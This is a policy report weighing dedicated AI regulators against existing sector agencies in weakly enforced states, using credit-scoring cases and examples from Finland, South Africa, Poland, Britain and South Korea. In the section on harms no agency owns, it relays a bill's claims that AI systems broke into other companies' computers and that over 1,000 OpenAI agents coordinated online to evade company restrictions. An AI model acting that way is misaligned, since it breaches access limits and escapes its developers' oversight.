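# New AI regulators in countries with weak enforcement

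## What regulatory layering and enforcement capacity mean

Many governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and each has to decide who will enforce them. A government can create a dedicated AI regulator, a public body whose main task is to oversee AI and which can investigate and penalise breaches. It can also leave AI to the agencies that already supervise banks, hospitals, employers and the handling of personal data. Some governments do both. The choice is harder where existing agencies lack enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills, legal powers and independence they need to find and penalise breaches. A new body may catch breaches that nobody was catching. It may also compete with the existing agencies for one small budget and the same few specialists, causing enforcement dilution, a fall in effective enforcement overall.

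### One refused loan

Lawyers use the term "jurisdictional overlap" when two or more agencies have legal authority over the same conduct. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because an algorithm gave the applicant a low score. The data protection authority could act because it enforces the limits on fully automated decisions. The central bank could act if it supervises lenders and doubts that this one understands its own model. The consumer agency could ask whether the bank treated a customer unfairly, and the equality commission could ask whether the score worked against women, older people or a minority. If the country has also created an AI regulator, that body could check how the bank tested and documented the system.

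In July 2015, a credit company in Finland, Svea Ekonomi, refused credit to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that because he had no payment defaults on record, the scoring system relied on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and gave points according to how often people in each group had poor credit records. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to a tribunal, which banned the practice in March 2018. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000.

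A year later the country's Data Protection Ombudsman ruled against the same company under different laws. The ombudsman rejected the company's upper age limit for credit and ordered it to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a customer who had complained (European Data Protection Board, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019). Although the tribunal had ruled on who was refused credit and the ombudsman on what data the company used and what it told people, both had to learn how the same lender scored its applicants.

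Such cases continue. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner reported a fine of nearly €500,000 on a financial company over automated handling of credit card applications. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) describes the case. According to PPC Land, a court in Wiesbaden ruled two months later that the German credit agency Schufa must explain an 85.96% score that preceded a refused loan, and it required the data protection authority to enforce this.

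### From detection to a collected penalty

A case against the bank has to pass through detection, investigation, decision, appeal and collection, and it can stall at any of them.

Somebody has to notice a breach before a regulator can act on it. When the Finnish applicant asked for reasons, the company replied that its decision needed no justification. Many people would have stopped there, and an applicant who never learns that a score decided the matter won't know to complain. An agency can also look for breaches itself, as the Data Protection Ombudsman did with Svea Ekonomi's customer notices, but that takes staff time away from the complaints already on file.

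The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took more than a year to investigate. The evidence came from the company's records, a public register of payment defaults and an outside firm that supplied the score. Without the legal power to demand such material and enough statistical knowledge to interpret it, an investigator has to close the case or leave it unresolved.

Next, someone with authority has to decide. The Finnish ombudsman tried and failed to reconcile the parties, then had to persuade a separate tribunal. Some agencies can issue fines under one law but not another. South Africa's Information Regulator can fine bodies that mishandle personal data, but under the access-to-information law it can only lodge a criminal complaint and rely on the police and prosecutors to pursue it.

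Appeals favour defendants who can afford a long case. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but did not. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises the European arms of much bigger companies, and under Irish law no fine is payable until a court has confirmed it. The commission's *Fines* page for April 2026 lists about €4.04 billion in fines and about €20 million collected, or about 0.5%. By number, the commission has collected 21 of the 35 fines, mostly from Irish organisations. Every fine above €17 million is still under appeal, including one of €225 million imposed on WhatsApp in August 2021. Ireland is a rich country with working courts, so the gap between fines imposed and collected probably comes from the appeals procedure more than from a shortage of staff.

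The choice between designs depends partly on which stage of enforcement is the bottleneck. Imagine that banks in one country unlawfully refuse 1,000 loans a year. The agency hears of 100, has investigators for 50, reaches a decision in 30, wins or avoids an appeal in 24 and collects a penalty in 18. A new complaints website that doubled the reports to 200 would not increase the number of penalties collected, because the agency could still investigate only 50. A second agency with its own investigators would increase that number, unless it hired them away from the first. If the courts are the bottleneck, neither change helps. A South African parliamentary committee made the same point about criminal justice in Parliament of South Africa's *Announcements, Tablings and Committee Reports* (2026), which says that more money for policing or prosecution will not have the desired effect while courts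 and legal aid remain underfunded.

Penalties are a rough measure of enforcement capacity, since an agency can change a lender's conduct without collecting a fine. The Finnish tribunal, for example, only threatened a fine, and its order became final without an appeal.

### Layering

The idea of layering comes from political scientists who study how institutions change without being abolished. In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen argued that existing theories understated how much was changing in rich, mostly Western democracies. Mahoney and Thelen built on that work in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* and defined layering as "the introduction of new rules on top of or alongside existing ones". Applied to regulators, it means adding a new rule or body without removing or reforming what is already there. For example, a new AI regulator is a layer if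 the data protection authority keeps all its existing powers.

The loan example also illustrates three alternatives to layering. Under displacement, the legislature takes away the data protection authority's powers over automated decisions and gives them to the new body. Under conversion, the law stays the same but officials put it to a new use, so the authority starts to treat an old privacy statute as an AI law. Mahoney and Thelen give an American example of conversion. Congress deliberately gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak powers when it created the agency in 1964, but its staff worked with civil rights groups to bring cases until the courts had stretched the law into one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes. Under drift, the rules stay the same while lenders replace their old methods with machine learning, and the rules gradually become less effective.

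Mahoney and Thelen argue that governments layer so often because defenders of an existing arrangement can usually block its removal but cannot always block an addition. Social Democrats in Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private schemes. An addition can still transform the original. A voucher scheme, for example, leaves neighbourhood schools formally intact but gradually reduces their local funding.

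In Mahoney and Thelen's summary table, neglect of the old rules is a mark of drift and not of layering, but a new AI regulator could involve both. If it recruits the data protection authority's best investigators, and complaints about hospitals and employers start to pile up, the country has layered and drifted at once. Enforcement dilution is this combination, and whether it happens is an empirical question that the definition of layering cannot settle.

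The concept also has critics. Van der Heijden (2011), in *Institutional Layering*, reviewed sixty years of its use and found that its meaning had gradually changed. Capano (2019), in *Reconceptualizing layering*, warned that it was becoming a catch-all for any gradual change and proposed treating it as a way of designing institutions. Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann, in *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, reviewed a decade of research and found that unclear concepts were among the main complaints about the wider theory. This vagueness affects how to classify a new agency. Mahoney and Thelen write in one place that layering does not bring in wholly new institutions, and in another that it attaches new institutions to old ones. A new agency fits the second description.

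A more serious objection for countries with weak enforcement is that the theory assumes strong formal institutions, as Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo point out in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, a study of Latin America. Where institutions are weak, they argue, governments often replace whole sets of rules, then replace the new ones too. An AI regulator in such a country might not last long enough to become a layer on existing institutions.

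### What makes an institution weak

Brinks and colleagues define an institution as a set of formal rules, and measure its strength as the difference between what happens under it and what would have happened without it. If banks would unlawfully refuse 1,000 applicants a year without a rule and 900 with it, the rule's strength is 100, even though its goal was to prevent all 1,000. The measure is an absolute number because the share of the goal achieved would make unambitious laws look strong. A law that only required banks to publish a statement on fairness could reach full compliance and change nothing, a weakness that Brinks and colleagues call insignificance. The other forms of weakness are noncompliance, where the state does not enforce the rules or cannot win cooperation with them, and instability, where the rules change too often.

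Distinguishing the rules from the organisation that enforces them lets researchers test whether more inspectors or better training improve compliance. Enforcement capacity is a property of the organisation, and outsiders can seldom observe it directly, though some signs of it are public.

South Africa's Information Regulator shows several signs of weak enforcement capacity. Unfilled posts are the easiest to spot. Mzekandaba (2025), in *Parly committee invites applications for InfoReg members*, reported in September 2025 that parliament was seeking two members for the regulator. Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced the committee's chosen candidates on 18 June 2026, almost nine months later. The regulator is also short of money. It had the smallest budget of all the entities that report to the justice committee, according to a Parliament of South Africa statement on the regulator's 2025/26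 plan. Its allocation for 2026/27 is R140.3 million, 3.4% more than the year before but 0.3% less after inflation. A late budget also weakens an agency, because it cannot hire investigators with money it may not receive.

That allocation passes through the budget of the justice department, which was the first body the regulator fined. The regulator fined it R5 million for failing to answer an enforcement notice after a cyberattack in 2021. The department went to court over the fine, as Ndlovu (2023) reported in *Justice department takes Info Regulator to court over R5-million fine*. The case was still in dispute nearly three years later, when BusinessTech's *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa* (2026) listed the regulator's largest penalties. The electoral commission and a laboratory company had each paid about R100,000. A second R5 million fine, on the education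 department, was before the courts, and a municipality's fine was being recovered after a court had halved it. The justice department could use the budget to punish the regulator, though nothing here shows that it has. A minister who can appoint, transfer or dismiss an agency's staff has a stronger means of punishing it.

Unused powers are the most ambiguous sign of an agency's enforcement capacity. The agency may lack investigators, it may have found few breaches, or the government may prefer that the powers go unused. More staff would not help in that last case. Brinks and colleagues describe how Latin American governments in the 1990s, wanting more flexible labour markets, left labour laws on the books but enforced them less.

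### Four ways to assign the work

Most arrangements that governments have tried are variants or mixtures of four models. In the sectoral model, existing regulators each oversee AI in their own field. American agencies did this in the early 2020s. IAPP's *Who you gonna call (and who's gonna call you)?*, a 2023 survey from an association of privacy professionals, mentions a notice from the consumer finance bureau that lenders using algorithms must give specific reasons for a refusal. In the centralised model, one body oversees AI across all fields. In the coordinating model, one body advises, pools experts and settles who acts, while other agencies enforce. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which joins the privacy, competition, communications and financial regulators, is a loose version. In the fourth model, the government gives AI to one existing agency, such as the telecoms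 or data protection regulator.

The designs differ in which parts of the enforcement chain agencies share and which they repeat.

| Design | Who pursues the refused loan | Shared | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral | Banking, data protection, consumer and equality agencies, each under its own law | Usually only the courts | Detection, investigation and decision |
| Centralised | The AI regulator under the AI law; older agencies under theirs | AI specialists and complaints about AI, within one body | Investigation and decision, wherever older laws also apply |
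| Coordinating body | The agency on which the coordinator settles | Complaint handling and technical experts | Legal teams and the power to decide |
| One existing agency | That agency, under its old law and the AI law together | Investigators, lawyers and fine collection across old and new duties | Investigation and decision, where other agencies' laws apply |

A centralised model ends duplication only if the legislature also takes powers away from the older agencies. Otherwise, the loan has a fifth possible enforcer. One drawback of centralising, which IAPP noted while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, is that it separates the people who police algorithms from the people who police human decisions in the same field. A loan officer and a scoring system can discriminate in the same way, but different agencies would handle them. Giving AI to one existing agency avoids the expense of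 a new body but puts old and new cases in one queue, and an overloaded agency may practise policy triage, doing some duties and delaying others. All four designs normally send appeals to the same courts, so none would by itself shorten a wait like the Irish one.

Parisini and Dervishaj (2025), in *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, classify authorities by how concentrated oversight is, whether the body is new, and whether it covers one sector or all. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, add a hybrid, a "competence center" inside an existing authority that brings lawyers and computer scientists together for particular cases. The Act sets a demanding standard of capacity for every design. According to Parisini and Dervishaj, authorities need permanently available staff who know AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental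 rights, safety risks and technical standards, but private employers can often pay such people more.

### Overseeing uses and overseeing models

The refused loan concerns one use of AI, a single lender's decision about a single applicant. The software behind the score may rest on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on. The model's maker may be abroad and may know nothing about the bank. Overseeing the model differs from overseeing the loan decision because there may be no applicant to complain, and the worry may be what the model could do rather than harm it has already done. To detect problems, regulators therefore have to test the model or require its maker to report.

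In the EU, national authorities handle most uses of AI, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, handles general-purpose models. As Novelli and colleagues explain, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk, and the law presumes such risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The maker must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents. It can also contest the classification, and Novelli and colleagues expect makers below the threshold to do so, perhaps as far as the EU's highest court. A national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products against EU law, can therefore pursue a bank that uses such a model without being able to test the model itself, though it may need answers from the people who can.

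## The case for a dedicated AI regulator

Supporters of a dedicated AI regulator usually start from the shortage of skilled people. Few people can test a general-purpose model or work out why a scoring system refused a loan, and most of those who can have job offers that pay more than a regulator does.

### Pooling scarce specialists

Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs wanted one new commission to enforce the EU's AI Act. According to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a study of Poland's draft law by the think tank interface, the ministry argued that Poland had so few AI specialists that one expert body would cost less than a separate team in every regulator. Separate teams would also mean regulators competing with one another to hire the same people.

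Suppose a state can employ 12 specialists and has six regulators that need them. If each regulator gets two, no pair is likely to cover statistics, software security, model testing and AI law. The two at the health regulator may have little to do in a month when the consumer agency receives 40 complaints about lenders. A single team of 12 can cover all four skills and work on whichever complaints come in. Separate regulators may also poach staff from one another. If that raises salaries from 100 to 130, the state's wage bill rises from 1,200 to 1,560 for the same 12 specialists.

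The case for a dedicated AI regulator resembles one that Abrams and Taylor made at the International Monetary Fund in 2000 for merging the supervisors of banks, insurers and securities firms. As interface notes, they thought that governments would always struggle to keep staff with highly marketable skills, and that a merged body could use the ones it had more efficiently.

The saving depends on whether the older regulators keep recruiting their own specialists. Poland's commission would enforce the AI Act, but the data protection authority would still have to enforce privacy law's limits on automated decisions, which takes much the same skills. If the authority keeps recruiting, the commission adds to the competition for staff. The saving also depends on the alternative, which in Poland's comparison was for every regulator to build its own team. In a country where no regulator would have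 hired anyone, a new body saves nothing, and the case for it has to be that someone should start hiring.

### Harms that no agency owns

Suppose one supplier sells the same scoring software to a bank, a letting agency and a recruiter, and the software marks down applicants born abroad. Three regulators each receive a handful of complaints, and each may take them for isolated mistakes. Officials who saw all the complaints could trace the problem to the supplier. Separate agencies could share their files, but supporters of merged financial supervision argued that one management can order its divisions to cooperate, while agencies with separate mandates have to negotiate.

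Other harms fall outside every agency's remit, and US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar based much of their case for a new federal regulator on them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of their bill from Sanders's Senate office, lists systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke into other companies' computers. It also describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet and worked together to evade the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. Casar called the technology "less regulated than the average food truck". Police can investigate a break-in afterwards, but the sponsors want an agency that examines systems while companies are still building them.

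This argument is much weaker for everyday uses of AI. Four enforcers could already act on the refused loan, and a country would do better to ask why none of them did than to assume that none had the authority.

### Starting afresh

An existing agency may have civil-service pay, a minister who controls its budget and a statute written without source code inspections in mind. Its best staff may have left. Changing all of that means amending several laws against the wishes of people who prefer the current arrangements. A single law can create a new agency and set its pay scales, its directors' terms of office and its powers.

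Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, suggested that creating a purpose-built institution might be quicker, cheaper and more effective than using time and political goodwill to restructure an old one. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's explanation of why governments layer so often, but Stix did not measure these advantages. She also warned that new institutions are hard to change and that experts disagree about how AI will develop. A government that designs an agency around today's AI systems may have to keep that design for decades.

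Poland's experience also suggests that a new body faces the same pressures as existing ones. The digital ministry first proposed an independent bureau to support the commission, with 100 staff by 2027 and 448 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new budget unit, and once suggested housing the commission in the telecoms regulator. The February 2026 draft made the bureau a unit of the digital ministry, with 70 staff and 278 million zloty. The commission lost 38% of its planned budget and much of its independence before the bill reached parliament. The unit would still be larger than Spain's AI agency, which had about 30 staff in mid-2025.

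### One place to complain

A single AI regulator gives companies one office to consult and one interpretation of the law. The public may benefit even more. Someone who is refused a loan can't be expected to know whether the problem falls under privacy, discrimination or banking law, and overworked agencies have good reason to decide that the complaint belongs to another agency. A body responsible for all AI complaints can't pass them on, and journalists and voters know whom to hold responsible when it fails.

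Critics of merged financial regulators argued that an agency with many goals is harder to hold to account than a specialist with one clear job. Similarly, an AI regulator responsible for both lending and hospitals could neglect lending for a year and say that hospitals had come first.

### Who has proposed one

The best-known early proposal is "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. He argued that lawsuits and criminal prosecutions would not cope with complex algorithms, and that the United States needed a specialist agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies must give the FDA evidence from trials that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. Tutt wanted an agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm, keep the dangerous ones off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective, and impose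 disclosure rules and limits on use.

The analogy with drug approval explains why supporters want checks before release. Users can't judge drugs or algorithms for themselves, and harm may show up only across thousands of cases. Such checks also put the work of gathering evidence on the company, which suits a regulator with few staff. The analogy fits general-purpose models less well. A drug is a fixed substance that doctors prescribe for particular conditions, so a trial has something definite to measure. But developers keep updating a general-purpose model, and people use it for tasks that nobody tested.

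At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, also called for an agency at the hearing. Stix notes that the European Parliament had already called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019.

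Most bills in Congress have proposed something smaller than a dedicated regulator. Senator Michael Bennet's *Assuring Safe, Secure, Ethical, and Stable Systems for AI Act* (2023) would have set up a task force on how to organise oversight. A later Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would place that office in the Commerce Department. A draft law would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in Commerce, according to a summary from Representative Obernolte's office. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require companies to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme and would fine those that deployed without complying at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It would also give the responsible cabinet secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent framework,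 according to the text on congress.wiki.

The Sanders-Casar bill, introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could disempower humanity, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Penalties go up to 20 years in prison. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and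 the bill has not become law.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still wanted an agency but opposed the bill. He thought that a permanent ban was too broad and that the bill focused too little on the harms AI already causes.

The term "AI regulator" covers bodies with very different jobs. The American department would oversee systems whose training used at least 10^25 computing operations, far more than a bank's credit-scoring system would use. Poland's commission would oversee credit-scoring systems and leave general-purpose models to the European Commission. Arguments about hacking by AI agents therefore support the American design but not the Polish one, and the reverse is true of arguments about refused loans.

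### What each power would require

Supporters usually want the new body to have some mixture of registration, auditing, inspection and licensing. These make very different demands on its staff.

Registration requires a company to tell the regulator that an AI system exists and what it is for. The regulator needs a clear definition of which systems must be registered, a database, and some way to find companies that don't register. Registration is cheap, and it helps with detection because officials can look into a lender's scoring system without waiting for an applicant who suspects one was used to complain.

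An audit compares a system and its records with a standard, which somebody has to write first. Outside firms can then do the audit, as they do for some high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. But the company being audited normally pays them, so the regulator has to approve the auditors and repeat some of their work.

To inspect an AI system, the regulator sends its own staff to demand documents, question engineers and test the system. They need a legal right of access and a court that will enforce it quickly, but neither helps much against a developer with no office in the country.

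Under a licensing system, a company may not operate until the regulator approves it. The regulator needs criteria for refusal, examiners who can judge the evidence, and lawyers to defend its refusals.

A regulator with 20 examiners who each work 200 days a year has 4,000 examiner-days a year. The days per case below are invented, but they show how quickly a regulator could use up that time.

| Task | Days per case | Cases a year if examiners did nothing else |
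|---|---|---|
| Check a registration | 0.5 | 8,000 |
| Review an outside audit | 5 | 800 |
| Carry out an inspection | 20 | 200 |
| Decide a licence application | 40 | 100 |

Who chooses a regulator's cases matters more than how many there are. A regulator with time for 200 inspections can pick the 200 companies that worry it most, but it can't choose which companies apply for a licence. If 300 apply in the first year and 200 of them have to wait, officials come under pressure to approve applications without proper checks. Where corruption is common, officials can also sell licences for bribes.

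The Sanders-Casar bill would make this dependence on staffing unusually direct. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause on advanced AI would begin at once and end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Unfilled posts would therefore prolong the pause. That might give companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but it would also let anyone who preferred a ban extend it by blocking appointments. Long vacancies are a real risk, as at South Africa's Information Regulator.

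### Objections and replies

AI is a set of techniques used in almost every industry, so it is hard to set limits on an AI regulator's authority. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, applies this objection to the American bill. The bill would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models can do that, so by their own description the bill would ban products already in use.

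Supporters can define which systems the law covers by computing power, as the American pause does, or by a list of sensitive uses, as the EU does. Poland's draft would also let a company ask in advance for a binding ruling on how the law applies to its product. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which a developer could build a more powerful system once it had shown "a capable independent authority" that it could control the system. This wording spares legislators an impossible definition by leaving the judgement to officials, so it requires the most of regulators where they are weakest.

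Industry capture and loss of funding are more serious worries. If one body holds all the power over AI, the industry has to win over only one set of officials, and a hostile minister has to cut only one budget. Licensing adds to the suspicion of capture, because a company the size of OpenAI can afford an application that would put a small competitor out of business. Supporters reply that a body covering many industries depends less on any one of them than a banking regulator depends on banks, and that a legislature can protect it with fixed terms of office and its own source of income. These protections last only as long as later governments respect them, and it is doubtful that they will in countries where rules change as often as Brinks and colleagues describe.

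The agency's staff would also have a great deal to learn, since an official who understands machine learning may not know what a safe dose is or how a bank provides for bad loans. Norway once tried to integrate financial supervision fully by having the same examiners cover banks and insurers. The 1999 World Bank study that interface cites found that the loss of specialised knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency, even though banking and insurance have much more in common than lending and surgery. Supporters can answer that Norway's mistake was to merge the examiners' jobs, and that one agency can keep separate teams for health and finance. The agency can also bring in outsiders, as Poland's draft does by giving other regulators seats on its commission. But every specialist whom the agency ties to one field leaves one fewer in the shared pool.

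### Claims the case depends on

The arguments for a dedicated regulator hold in a given country only if certain facts do.

- Technical staff are the bottleneck, and not, as with Ireland's largest fines, the courts.
- The money and the people are new. If they come out of the older agencies, the likely result is enforcement dilution.
- Independence and better pay survive the budget process, including the budgets of governments that did not create the body.
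- Enough harm crosses sectors or falls outside them. A government could check by counting the complaints that its existing agencies turned away because they lacked jurisdiction, as opposed to those they accepted and never opened.
- It is easier to teach an AI specialist about hospitals than to teach a hospital inspector about AI. If it is the other way round, the specialists belong in the agencies that already know the field.

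## The case for using existing regulators, with or without a coordinator

People who want to leave AI to existing regulators argue first that these agencies know their fields. Software causes harm in a particular bank, clinic or personnel office, which an agency usually supervises already. A new AI regulator could need years to acquire the powers, inspectors and contacts that this agency has.

### What a sector regulator already has

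Suppose a hospital uses a program to spot early signs of blood poisoning, and the program misses 6% of cases. An AI specialist could confirm that figure without knowing whether the hospital had done anything wrong. The program is saving lives if nurses working without it miss 10%, but the hospital should switch it off if they miss 3%. The health regulator knows how many cases nurses normally miss, or knows whom to ask. Similarly, a banking supervisor that receives regular figures from every lender can tell whether one bank refuses an unusual share of loan applications.

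Sector regulators also already have reason to visit the firms they supervise. An examiner who is at a bank to review its bad loans can also ask how it scores applicants. If that adds two days at each of 100 banks, the supervisor spends 200 days of staff time. Inspectors from a new AI regulator, who have never seen the banks' records, might need ten days at each, or 1,000 in all. These numbers are invented, but a difference of that kind would matter to a regulator with few staff.

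Some existing regulators, such as bank supervisors, also control licences. A bank can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it can't operate without a licence. Supervisors seldom withdraw a large bank's licence, because its customers would suffer, but they can restrict new lending or demand more capital. The companies appealing against Ireland's largest privacy fines don't need a licence from the Data Protection Commission, so they risk little by fighting it for years.

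*Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) makes this case for the United States. Federal agencies can demand documents that companies treat as trade secrets, and they can act on a risk before anyone has suffered the concrete injury that a private lawsuit requires. They can also rewrite their own rules faster than Congress can pass a law. Sharma and Rozenshtein thought a single AI agency had "serious drawbacks", but they acknowledged that existing agencies have weaknesses too, including chronic underfunding and priorities that change with each president.

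Supporters elsewhere reason similarly. Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, told a parliamentary committee that he expected several bodies to end up overseeing AI, each suited to its sector, and noted that health and finance already had authorities (openparliament.ca has the transcript). Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, argued that Kenya's central bank could already do much of what a proposed AI commissioner would do for banking. Central banks are often among the better-funded agencies in poorer countries, so the argument is strongest for lending. It is much weaker for hiring, which may have only a small labour inspectorate to supervise it, or no supervisor at all.

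### Old laws and new software

Much of what people fear from everyday AI is already illegal, and existing regulators have acted on AI without waiting for an AI statute. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had brought under a 1967 age discrimination law. The company's software had automatically rejected women of 55 and over and men of 60 and over. The FDA, which Tutt took as the model for an AI agency, has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI under a 1976 law on devices.

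But a law against the harm doesn't help anyone notice it. The iTutorGroup case came to light because a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. Few people would think to do that. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people often don't know that AI has played a part in a decision about them. This is a problem for any regulatory design, but sector inspectors at least don't depend entirely on complaints.

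Existing law also tends to cover the company that uses an AI system but not the one that built it. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to their customers, who are often less powerful and less able to find the fault. The claim that existing laws are enough is therefore fairly strong for a bank's scoring system but weak for the general-purpose model it is built on.

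Using an existing agency saves the time it takes to find offices, directors and investigators, but it saves much less time when the law itself is new. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had known since 2020 that it would enforce the country's online safety law. Parliament passed the law in October 2023, and the first duties on companies took effect in March 2025. Ofcom already had a large staff, but it still needed about 17 months to write the codes and guidance.

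### Britain's regulator-led approach

Britain has followed this model more deliberately than most countries. In March 2023 its Conservative government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, the principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and get redress. They had no legal force, and the white paper proposed no new regulator. In February 2024 the government set aside £10 million to help regulators acquire the skills they needed.

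The UK's main regulators told a House of Commons committee that they were "well-placed" to deal with AI, according to *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a 2024 article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They had an obvious motive to say so, since Parliament might give the work to someone else if they admitted they couldn't cope. The committee welcomed a government review of whether the regulators needed more powers, but warned that a general election would delay any new law to fill the gaps.

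Ministers have kept to the model since, though with growing doubts. The king's speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 planned bills and did not mention further AI regulation (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*). In September a government spokesperson conceded that the existing framework might not always be enough as AI improves (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)). The same month the human rights committee called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) counted 20 recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which campaigners sent to the prime minister on 1 December. The next day, news emerged that ministers would seek international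 agreement on safeguards, through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, before any dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

For the most capable models, though, the government has begun to look beyond sector regulators. In October it proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A government can consistently leave loans to the financial regulator and want its own powers over the companies that build the models, because banking supervisors are not responsible for checking whether a model can break into computers.

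Britain's regulators are well funded by world standards, yet a joint parliamentary committee opposed leaving AI to them without a new body. Supporters of using existing regulators can fairly reply that a committee's hearings show where the law has gaps, not that a new agency would have won more cases.

### South Korea's lead ministry

South Korea passed a general AI law without creating a separate regulator. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the law and can investigate companies and order them to correct breaches. A committee under the president coordinates policy across government. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, keeps its own powers, as do the financial regulators.

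Under the act, loan screening can count as a "high-impact" use, and the company must then manage the risks, be able to explain results and keep people in charge of the system. A company that has already taken equivalent measures under another law counts as having met these duties, so a bank doesn't have to prove the same thing to both its financial supervisor and the ministry. This rule is easy to write, and other countries could copy it whichever design they choose.

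The arrangement's sanctions are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any, so there is almost no record of enforcement to judge. Another weakness is that the ministry also promotes the AI industry it polices. The privacy commission, an older regulator, had already got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea over its handling of personal data in February 2025, nearly a year before the act took effect.

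### What a coordinator can share

A coordinating body is meant to pool AI specialists while leaving cases with the sector regulators. The state with 12 specialists and six regulators could keep one specialist in each regulator and put the other six in a central office. The specialist at the health regulator, for example, would know the field and could tell when a program needs testing. The central six would do the testing for whichever regulator needed it.

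A central office can also buy computing power and test data once for all agencies, run a single website for questions or complaints, and decide which agency leads when several could act. Agencies can do some of this by agreement, but other parts need a law.

| Task | What agencies can do by agreement | What needs legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Lend staff and train together | Make a reluctant agency lend or accept them |
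| Testing | Share tools and methods | Make a company hand over its system or data |
| Entry point | Run a joint website or advice service | Make an agency open the case it receives |
| Who leads | Agree case by case | Decide when two agencies both claim a case, or both refuse it |
| Information | Publish joint research | Pass on confidential files that a statute protects |

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose membership is voluntary, is a good test of how far regulators can coordinate by agreement alone. The privacy, competition and communications regulators founded it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021. CREATe, a research centre, describes the forum as its members' collective agent rather than a regulator in its own right, and notes similar arrangements in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland.

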